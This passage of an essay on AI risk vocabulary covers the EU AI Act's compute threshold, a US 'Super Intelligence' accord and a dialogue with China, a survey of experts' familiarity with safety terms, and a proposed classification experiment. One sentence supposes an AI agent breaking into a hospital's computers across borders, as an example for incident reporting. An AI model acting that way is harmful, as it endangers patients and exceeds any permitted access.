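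The EU's AI Act regulates a broad category of AI, general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk that comes from a model's most advanced capabilities and could have a significant impact across the EU. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. Training compute doesn't directly measure planning or power, but a regulator can check it, whereas nobody can yet check a model for strategic awareness.

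The Act's introductory text mentions several of the ideas behind the risk-specific terms, including control problems related to alignment with human intent and models that copy themselves or train other models. Lawmakers could therefore include the concerns of Carlsmith, Karnofsky and Critch without using their terms.

In September 2026 the US government instead used one of the oldest and broadest terms, "Super Intelligence", in the title of an accord with leading technology companies. The Associated Press reported that President Trump and the heads of the companies had signed the accord, under which the companies would police themselves. Its measures are internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, all of which companies could adopt for models far below Bostrom's standard. The name conveys how serious the subject is, but the measures would work much the same under another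 name.

The same month, the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. By the American account, Axios reported, both sides had agreed to the term. According to The Express Tribune, China's statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments evidently did not need to agree on a title to meet, and a vague name may even have helped, for the same reasons that general terms are useful elsewhere. A vague name will help less with the channel for AI incidents that they announced at the same time. Officials need to know, for example, whether to report an AI agent that breaks into a hospital's computers in one country from a server in the other.

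### How many researchers know the words

Few people may know the existing terms, which matters to anyone who wants more precise ones. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts about their views and their familiarity with safety concepts. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, which Bostrom had named more than a decade earlier. "Prepotent AI" is unlikely to be better known.

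However, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so most of these experts didn't need the vocabulary to take the problem seriously. The least concerned were also the least familiar with the concepts. Field suggests that better communication should start with those concepts, which might help. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, so the correlation doesn't show that learning the terms would make anyone more concerned. The survey also had only 111 respondents, a small sample of a large field.

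### When more names help

The number of terms in a field is a poor measure of whether it has fragmented. Doctors use thousands of names for diseases, and the names are useful because different diseases need different treatments. Companies' separate thresholds for hacking and weapons are likewise useful, because each calls for different precautions. The narrower term "long-term planning agent" is also useful alongside "APS system", because a ban needs to cover fewer systems than a warning does.

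Fragmentation does harm when people unknowingly apply a conclusion about one meaning of a term to another, as the reader did with HLMI, or ignore evidence because it appears under an unfamiliar name. Writers can help prevent both by explaining how their term relates to the older ones, which takes a few lines in an appendix. Reusing someone else's term with a new meaning is usually worse than coining another one. At least some readers will look up an unfamiliar acronym, but few would look up "strategic awareness" if they thought they knew what it meant.

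A simple experiment could help distinguish harmful fragmentation from useful specialisation. Researchers who use different terms could read the same descriptions of 20 AI systems and decide which ones qualify under their own term. If people who use the same term disagreed, they would need a better definition. If they agreed, they could try to predict how users of another term had classified the systems. Groups that could predict each other's classifications could use each other's evidence, even if they kept their own terms. A good first test would be Matteucci and colleagues' prediction that experts would agree about Property X.
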